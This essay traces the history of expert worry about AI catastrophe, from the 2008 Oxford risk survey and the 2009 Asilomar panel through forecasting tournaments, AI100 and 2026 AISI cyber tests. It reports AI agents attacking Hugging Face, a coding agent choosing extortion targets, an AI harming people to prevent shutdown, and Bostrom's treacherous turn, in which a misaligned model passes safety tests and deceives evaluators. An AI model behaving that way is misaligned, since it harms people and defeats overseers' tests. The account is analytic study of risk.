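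He thought people would get only one chance to make the AI friendly. If they failed, there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He also thought somebody was bound to build such a machine, because governments could not control the spread of computers. Regulation and money would not easily solve the problem, so he wanted extensive mathematical research on how to make an AI friendly. If it succeeded, the AI could help people deal with the other dangers.

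The diagram shows that a very alien mind is possible, not that developers would build one. They don't choose minds at random, and today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. These models also can't improve themselves by tidying up their source code, because most of their ability lies in billions of numbers that developers set through long and expensive training. That training needs huge data centres, which are easier for a government to find than ordinary computers. If a much cheaper training method were found, Yudkowsky's point would hold again.

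Yudkowsky's claim that we have only one chance matters most, because it separates AI from the other dangers at the conference. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian rocket for an American attack. President Yeltsin held back, and everyone could learn from the mistake. AI developers have had warnings too, and OpenAI changed its barriers after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Yudkowsky could reply that such lessons come from systems people can still stop, and may not apply to the first one they can't. Studying only the weaker systems can't settle whether the lessons will apply. In a draft of his chapter for the book, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that AI's greatest danger is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

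### What the reporters made of it

Ronald Bailey, who covered the conference for the magazine *Reason*, accepted that AI and nanotechnology were in a different class from nuclear weapons because they could cause extinction. But he called Yudkowsky's request for more research "somewhat self-serving", since Yudkowsky's own institute did such research, and noted that Joy had proposed relinquishment instead. He also reported that the bioethicist James Hughes wondered how long it would be before "Sarah Connor Brigades", named after the heroine of the *Terminator* films, began shooting AI researchers. Bailey joked that he should perhaps stop covering the Singularity Institute's conferences. Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!* discloses that the Future of Humanity Institute paid for his travel.

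Michael Brooks told *New Scientist* readers in *The end of the world is not nigh* (2008) that they might never have been safer. He reported that experts were handling the major threats well, including bioterrorism, nuclear war and asteroids. The virologist John Oxford told him that governments could stop an influenza outbreak for the first time in history. The response to COVID-19 in 2020 makes that confidence look misplaced, although the disease is not influenza. Brooks called the risks from AI and nanotechnology "unquantifiable" and moved on after a short quotation from Yudkowsky, but participants at the Oxford conference had given numerical estimates of both.

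### The survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers (half the answers were higher and half lower). The last column, added here, divides the figure for extinction by the figure for a billion deaths.

| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
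| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% | |

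AI's rank depends heavily on the size of the disaster. It ranks seventh of the eight dangers for causing a million deaths, but ties for first with nanotechnology weapons for causing extinction. Rees and Posner, who ranked biological dangers first, were thinking mainly about mass death in the near future, and the participants broadly agreed with them on that.

The last column shows why the order changes. Extinction would also kill more than a billion people, so anyone who gives extinction a probability E and a billion deaths a probability B must believe that a disaster on the billion scale has a chance of

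E / B

of killing everyone. The medians give 5/5, or 1, for AI and 2/10, or 0.2, for an engineered pandemic. Participants thus treated AI as less likely to strike but harder to survive. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that people would have nowhere to hide, whereas a disease usually leaves survivors.

A ratio of medians is only a guide, however, because it may not match what most individuals thought. Suppose that three people give AI these chances:

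| Person | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

Both medians are 5%, but A and C think such a disaster would probably leave survivors. Round numbers are also a problem, because some people may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### How far to trust the numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They plotted every answer as a dot but did not state how many people took part. The participants had chosen to spend several days discussing global catastrophes, and some had written chapters about them, so they were probably more worried than other experts in their fields.

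The survey also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a space blank because they thought the risk was zero. If, for example, 60 people returned the form and 20 of them skipped the question about AI for that reason, the true median would be a quarter of the way up the other 40 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. The published median of 5% is halfway up those answers, so the true median could be much lower.

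Several categories overlap. Nuclear war is also a kind of war, and if a superintelligence killed people with an engineered virus, the deaths could belong in two rows. The eight extinction figures add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% without nuclear war. The gap between these sums and the overall estimate of 19% may represent dangers missing from the list, although medians need not add up. Participants suggested several such dangers, including a totalitarian world government and threats nobody had thought of.

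Sandberg and Bostrom also named two mental habits that could have distorted the answers. Unpacking bias leads people to give a larger total when a danger is divided into parts. The availability heuristic leads people to judge an event likelier if examples come to mind easily, as disasters do after several days of lectures about them. Four days after the conference, Sandberg wrote on his blog that asking people for likelihoods invites bias and politics, and leads them to confuse probability with concern. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg (2008) nevertheless listed much the same top concerns as the poll: biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs".

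The smallest figures have a problem of their own, which Sandberg, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Toby Ord explained in a lecture on the last day. A calculated risk is correct only if the calculation is. Suppose someone calculates a 0.03% chance of extinction, the median for nuclear terrorism, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.13%

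and most of it comes from the possible mistake.

The participants' advice to governments was much clearer on biology than on AI. For biology, they suggested defences against misuse, early detection and perhaps a global body like the one that assesses climate change. They disagreed about emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people had them first, so a government that accepted the 5% estimate would still not have known whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

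### Ord's estimates

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the database compiled by Aird (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in a million from asteroids or comets. He put the total risk at 1 in 6. Ord meant the numbers to show the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective.

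Ord's ranking of the risks resembles the Oxford one, and in both AI is two and a half to three times as dangerous as engineered disease. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Ord had spoken at the 2008 conference and belonged to the same circle. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates.

James Fodor, who wrote a critical reply to Ord, put the risk at 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics. These figures are far lower than Ord's, but he still rated AI the greater risk. He covered only one route to an AI catastrophe, however, and said nobody should take his figures very seriously. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had given a range of 0 to 10% for AI, so it could rank anywhere from last to first among the dangers they considered.

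### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a more careful attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, it included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. FRI offered money for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so FRI scored the long-range ones partly by how well participants predicted each other's answers.

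The table compares the median extinction estimates with the earlier ones. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. Ord's figures run to 2120 and also include disasters that leave people alive but ruin humanity's future. Each expert figure for a single danger comes from specialists in that danger.

| Danger | Oxford, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 |
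|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered and natural disease | 2.05% | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% |

AI ranked first for extinction every time, although in 2008 it tied with nanotechnology weapons. Later comparisons largely left out nanotechnology. Ord included it in a category of other man-made dangers, to which he gave 2%, and the tournament concentrated on AI, disease and nuclear weapons. The order of disease and nuclear war is less settled, because the superforecasters reversed it. Williams writes that every group of experts considered disease the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which doesn't fit the medians in the table. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey on disease, so a few different answers could have changed their figure.

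The estimated risks changed much more than their order. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about a thirteenth of the Oxford one. They ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a disaster that would kill more than 10% of people within five years, about 800 million in 2022. Rose Hadshar gives their median estimates for such a disaster as 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered disease. Dividing their extinction estimates by these figures gives 0.18 for AI, 0.02 for nuclear weapons and 0.01 for engineered disease. The superforecasters therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, unlike the Oxford participants, going by their median answers. But they still considered an AI catastrophe much more likely to cause extinction than a nuclear or engineered-disease one.

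In Hadshar's summary of the teams' reasons, sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others answered that an AI might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places is good if the AI kills people as a by-product of something else, but weaker if it sees any survivor as a threat.

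When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded compared with the other dangers. Someone who thought so could consider AI less likely than nuclear war to cause mass death and still give it more of the extra money.

### Why the two groups disagreed

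Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. They suggest that participants looked for evidence supporting what they already believed. The choice of experts probably matters too. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote its finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

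According to the same discussion, when FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An FRI employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, which seems likely, but nobody had tested this. The effect also casts doubt on the exact figures from Oxford. It casts less doubt on the ranking of the dangers, unless the wording affects estimates for some dangers more than others.

 

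FRI later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, as FRI's research director Ezra Karger explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question and came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely changed their estimates. Even the most informative event FRI could identify that might happen by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

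The two camps disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried camp put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when the danger would arrive.

### How the forecasts have fared

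By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

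This doesn't prove that the experts are right about extinction. They were too optimistic about green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. FRI also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks.

But the superforecasters' answers show how faster progress would change their estimates. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Someone who shares the superforecasters' reasoning and now expects such AI by 2070 would put the risk at about 1%. That is a fifth of the Oxford figure but more than ten times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war.

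## Why did the Asilomar panel of 2009 favour nearer problems?

Seven months after the Oxford conference, where the only lecturer on AI came from a small private institute, some of the best-known researchers in AI met to consider whether machines might escape human control. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, had set up a panel on the subject in 2008. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

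AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. One was Margaret Boden, the historian of AI who had written about the 1972 meeting at Villa Serbelloni. Two others, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, later publicly criticised the fear of superintelligence. Under its terms of reference, which cited Good and Vinge, the panel had to consider when AI might match or surpass people, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The members split into three subgroups and talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them then met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

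### What the panel concluded

That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described a group that was enthusiastic about AI and expected it to improve medicine, transport, education and science. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on these subjects wanted AI researchers to tell outsiders that such radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to direct attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

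The panel nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems might behave. Testing covers only some of the situations a program may meet, while verification by proof can cover all of them. A program with 40 yes-or-no inputs, for example, has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, which would take almost 35 years to test at 1,000 a second. This research would be useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. But a proof shows only that a program meets its written requirement, so engineers could verify that Wiener's bottle factory maximises output even though doing so would bankrupt its owner.

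Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully and distinguish its different kinds, because this would help them estimate how likely each kind was. If experts still had to define the event before they could estimate its probability, they were poorly placed to follow the advice about outreach and assure the public that the probability was low.

The chairs did not attach a number or a date to "low likelihood". If the chance of a large-scale loss of control were 0.1% every year, most people would call the ten-year risk of about 1% low, but not the risk of about 9.5% over a century. The panel was supposed to consider timing, and AAAI's page calls one subgroup "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the corresponding part of the chairs' report is headed "Shorter-Term Challenges" and contains no dates.

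The panel gave no number, so it is hard to tell how far it disagreed with the Oxford participants, whose median estimate for extinction by superintelligence before 2100 was 5%. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance can reasonably call herself sceptical about it. The two groups may have disagreed more about how to respond to the risk than about how likely it was.

### The problems the panel preferred

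The second subgroup was most concerned about people who might use AI to do harm. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet done so. But they could easily imagine viruses and worms that learn and reason, collect information about a person or organisation over a long period, and then secretly do something damaging. They wanted research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to begin before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

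The subgroup also recommended work on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and on smoother transitions between automatic and human control. Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of how such a transition can go wrong. In 1985 one of the plane's engines lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. This closely resembles Wiener's concern about an operator who understands too late what a machine has been doing, so the panel's list of nearer problems did include a form of loss of control.

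The third subgroup considered law and ethics. It asked who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. It also discussed machines that might one day choose medical treatments or targets for weapons, and machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings.

The panel therefore recommended precautions against AI crime without any evidence that it had happened, but wanted to reassure people about superintelligence, for which there was no evidence either. This difference is defensible because criminals and malware already existed in 2009, so predicting AI crime required assuming only that AI would improve and that criminals would use it. Predicting a takeover also required assumptions about what a future machine would pursue and whether people could stop it. In addition, researchers could start work on detecting intruders immediately, whereas nobody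 knew what kind of program a superintelligence would be.

Horvitz gave another reason in 2014, in a memo for the study that grew out of the panel. He thought that people were already dying because useful AI reached hospitals and roads too slowly, and that such delays would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised. He also asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or even shut down important research. A professional society has an obvious interest in preventing that, which is a good reason to want to see its members' arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong about the danger.

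### The Asilomar meeting of 1975

AAAI chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. Three years earlier, researchers had shown that they could cut almost any DNA molecule and splice the pieces into a new one, which bacteria would then copy in huge numbers. Lewis's *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* describes one hazard that scientists feared. If someone put genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, the bacteria might multiply in people and cause more cancer. A committee of prominent scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until scientists had discussed the danger at an international meeting.

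Over three days, the participants worked out containment rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more hazardous. Physical containment meant specially equipped laboratories, safe procedures and trained staff. Biological containment meant using bacteria too delicate to survive outside a laboratory, and carriers of DNA that could multiply only in certain hosts.

The two kinds work best together. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting bacteria out, and escaped bacteria have a 1 in a million chance of establishing themselves. The chance of both is 1 in a billion. But if a technician picks up a hardy strain by mistake, only the laboratory's own precautions remain, and the chance that bacteria escape and establish themselves could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

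Lewis reports that most of the scientists involved saw little risk in most of the experiments. But they had little hard data, and few wanted to take the chance of being "catastrophically wrong". The meeting ended the moratorium and helped persuade Congress that biologists could regulate themselves. The biologists later relaxed or dropped many of the rules as they learned more, and by 2009 Lewis knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA.

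Critics later objected that scientists alone had made a policy that affected everyone. The participants had also discussed only laboratory safety, leaving out biological warfare, gene therapy, patents and genetically modified food. Lewis defends this choice, arguing that a broader meeting would never have settled the safety question. He is probably right, and he concedes that parallel discussions with a wider public might have reduced the later conflicts. But his own account weakens the case for narrow meetings. The biologists dealt very well with a danger that turned out to be slight, but left aside several disputes that lasted for decades. They also left out deliberate misuse while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

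### Why the chairs rejected the parallel

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with scientists who took responsibility for their work, and they hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' report from 1975. But they added that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had urgently needed to respond to a fast-moving technique during a moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

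| | Biologists, 1975 | AI researchers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in question | Already in laboratories | Superintelligence, which nobody knew how to build |
| Research before the meeting | Some experiments postponed | No pause |
| Participants' view of the danger | Mostly small | Mostly unlikely |
| Journalists | Invited | Not present |
| Outcome | Graded safety rules | Interim report with ideas for research |

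The chairs were right that the two situations differed. The biologists knew which experiments worried them and could stop doing those, whereas no AI researcher in 2009 could have named an experiment that would make superintelligence safer if postponed. Lewis, speaking that July about tiny self-replicating machines, thought people would discuss such a danger seriously only once they agreed that the technology existed or was very likely to arrive soon.

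But the chairs did not mention that most experts at both meetings thought the danger small or unlikely. The biologists took precautions anyway, in case they were wrong. So scepticism can't explain why the AI panel saw less need to act, and the chairs' argument depends almost entirely on the slow pace of AI.

Their report contained some evidence against relying on that pace. In the same paragraph, they noted that companies were putting AI to use faster, people were depending more on automation, and software toolkits would soon bring advanced methods to developers outside the research community.

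In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main change was that machines had begun to see and hear, using neural networks. The core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admits that researchers, many of whom had given up on neural networks, had not predicted this advance, so the disappointing pace of 2009 was a poor guide to the next five years.

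Experts still misjudge the pace of AI progress, even over much shorter periods. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the earlier projections too. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second.

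In his slides, Selman also gave a better reason to doubt the parallel. Biologists could make their work much safer with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which self-driving cars need. This is true, but it is a reason to start early. If AI has no equivalent of a sealed laboratory, researchers who wait until the danger is close will have fewer ways to limit it than the biologists had.

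Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves. He suggested provable limits on their behaviour, or separate AI modules that watch a running system. OpenAI now uses monitoring software of this second kind to stop its models.

### What the *New York Times* reported

The panel presented some of its discussions to other researchers on 15 July 2009, at a public session in Pasadena announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later, before the chairs had published their report, John Markoff described the panel to a much larger audience in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009).

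Markoff began with a robot that recharges itself, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and Predator drones. He wrote that the scientists were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Horvitz and Selman, by contrast, described enthusiasm and optimism, and did not mention limits on research.

Further down, however, Markoff reported that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and doubted that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, so he agreed with the chairs on the central question. His headline misstated the scientists' worry, since most of what worried them did not require a machine that could outsmart anyone. Some computer viruses, for example, had reached what they called the "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence, meaning that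 people could not exterminate them.

Markoff also included points that are missing from the chairs' report. The researchers thought robots that could kill autonomously either existed already or soon would, and they expected machines to destroy a widening range of jobs. After speaking to Horvitz, Markoff wrote that scientists might conduct some research in a high-security laboratory. That is physical containment, as in 1975, which seems inconsistent with the chairs' claim a few weeks later that the parallel with 1975 did not extend so far.

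The meeting was private and Markoff's account came from interviews, so it is unclear whether he chose the most alarming parts or the chairs left them out. Both may be partly true. He also dated the meeting to 25 February, a minor error if AAAI's records are correct.

Tom Mitchell, of Carnegie Mellon University, said he had arrived optimistic, thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions", and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. He wanted to speak out about the amount of data that companies and others collect about people's personal lives, though a hurried reader might think he now feared superintelligence.

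Horvitz told Markoff that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that in some ways resembled the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. This may well describe some singularity enthusiasts, and it explains why people might want to believe in an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show any mistake in Good's argument for one.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to talk to the public early. He said that if they waited until the sides were entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food, people would talk past each other. AAAI had first met in private, while the biologists had let reporters in.

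### The report that never came

The chairs promised that a final report would follow the interim one. In 2012 a book on the singularity reprinted the interim report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a note that the final version had still not appeared. AAAI's page for the panel has only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, so the panel almost certainly never issued a final report.

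The panel recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not share it. Some readers complained online that they could find nothing that justified the panel's position. Their complaint is fair, because rejecting Good's conclusion requires rejecting a step in his argument, and Horvitz and Selman did not say which step the panelists doubted.

As a result, nobody could tell what ought to change the panelists' minds. If they were sceptical because AI was progressing slowly, the advances of the next five years should have made them less sceptical, and Selman's slides suggest that many researchers did change their minds this way. But if they thought people would always be able to correct a machine, faster progress would be no reason to reconsider.

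Selman's slides also help explain the panel's preference. He recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and struck the panelists as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The source of a warning is weak evidence about whether it is right, and concern had also come from inside the field. Minsky had given such a warning in 1984, and many of the computer scientists polled in 1972 had taken the risk of a takeover seriously.

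The 2012 book printed two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the panel's report reflected the field's frustration at waiting so long for a breakthrough. He argued that one could still come fairly soon, and mentioned a promising area, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He warned that dismissing the possibility might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". That autumn a deep neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

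Vinge wrote the other reply, which was surprisingly mild given that he had predicted in 1993 that the human era would end. He agreed with the panel about improving the tools that help people and machines work together, and considered this the most important way to get a good outcome. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons.

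### From one year of study to a hundred

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too big for one study. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that year. The programme, called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), appoints a new panel every five years to report on the field.

In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) listed 18 topics for the programme, including criminal uses of AI and loss of control. His tone had changed since 2009, and he now asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise, and what research could make it less likely. He still thought studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

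The first AI100 report appeared in 2016. According to a summary reposted as *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, its panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had built machines with lasting long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years.

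The verdict was correct for 2016. But the word "imminent" makes it an argument for dealing with the problem later, and the panel did not estimate how long researchers would need to prepare. The remark about intent also sets too strict a test for danger, since Wiener's factory and the greenhouse controller could both do damage without any intent.

The third report came out in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) names Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, as chair of the panel that wrote the report. According to AI100, Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar in 2009, now chairs the standing committee that oversees the study. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Another is that powerful AI systems might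 themselves cause real harm through cyberattacks, as well as the harm people do with them.

Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) links the first of these conclusions to the attack on Hugging Face in July. It adds that the new panel admits the 2021 report failed to foresee ChatGPT. The study that grew out of the sceptical 2009 panel has therefore moved far from that panel's views, but the panel had doubted a *large-scale* loss of control. People stopped the July attack, so it counts more against the panel's general confidence than against that specific doubt.

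### Criminals and computer networks

The panel's forecast about criminals came true about 16 years later, so the warning came early enough to be useful. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data and extort money. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* explains that the agent made some of the decisions itself, such as which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Horvitz and Selman had imagined something close to this, software that reasons about its victims and then harms them.

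In December 2026, AISI published a test of how far the underlying ability has come. It had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, it succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

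Twelve successes in a row suggest that the model's true success rate is probably above 78%, since at that rate it would have only about a 5% chance of such a streak, but they don't prove that it never fails. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

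The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked one important protection that did not work in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he called it a significant step up and wanted organisations to reassess their risks.

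Those caveats limit what the test can show about a particular bank or hospital. They matter less for judging the 2009 forecast that future malware might learn and reason its way to a goal. The models in the test received only a starting point and an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

### Cloned voices and other forecasts

Markoff also reported that the Asilomar panel asked what a criminal could do with a speech system that passes for a human being. According to Infobae, the AI100 panel of 2026 could answer that criminals use cloned voices for fraud and extortion, and it no longer considers a recording reliable evidence by itself.

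The scale of this fraud is hard to establish. The panel cites FBI figures that put losses from internet crime in the United States at almost $21 billion in 2025, up 26% (about $4.3 billion) in a year, and attributes much of the increase to AI. But the figures cover every kind of online crime, so they don't show how much was lost to scams that used cloned voices. They do support the 2009 panel's view that the danger exists.

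Several of the 2009 panel's other concerns have also become real. The 2026 panel found that weapons had already carried out lethal attacks in active conflicts without a person making the decision. It also warned about toys and chatbots that simulate affection for children, which resembles the third subgroup's worry about machines that only appear to care. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed work. However, an Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people but no rise in unemployment, and researchers in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours.

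This is a good record, much better than that of most AI forecasts from the period. But a correct forecast about fraud is not evidence that the panelists were right to rank superintelligence lower. They also treated the two subjects as more separate than they turned out to be. They saw intelligent hacking as something malicious people would do, and loss of control as a theme that futurists and novelists had exaggerated. The attack on Hugging Face had no criminal behind it, and it came less than a year after Anthropic's report of the extortionist. The panel wanted research on detecting intruders for use against criminals, but it would have been equally useful against OpenAI's agents.

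## How did the worry reach governments after 2009, and what did critics say?

In 2009, the Asilomar panel wanted AI researchers to reassure the public about superintelligence. By November 2023, several of the field's most senior researchers had urged governments to act. That month, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Between 2009 and 2023, the reasons for worrying changed less than who was willing to give them in public.

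### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He took much of its reasoning from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, but set it out more fully and answered common objections. He argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing almost any aim. This was his reply to people who hoped that a very clever machine would realise that a harmful goal was foolish. He also argued that a machine could kill people without hating them. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he pointed out that people are made of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms".

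He also described a "treacherous turn". While a machine with the wrong goals is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It may misbehave only when nobody can stop it. Some simple probability, which is not Bostrom's, shows how this could undermine safety tests. Suppose that a machine has the wrong goals with probability p. If its goals are right it always passes the test, and if they are wrong it passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that its goals are wrong is

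pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If there is a 20% chance that a machine is bad, and the test catches nine bad machines in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 2.4%. But if bad machines recognise the test and always behave well during it, they all pass, and the chance stays at 20%. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators in simulations, so this problem is no longer purely theoretical.

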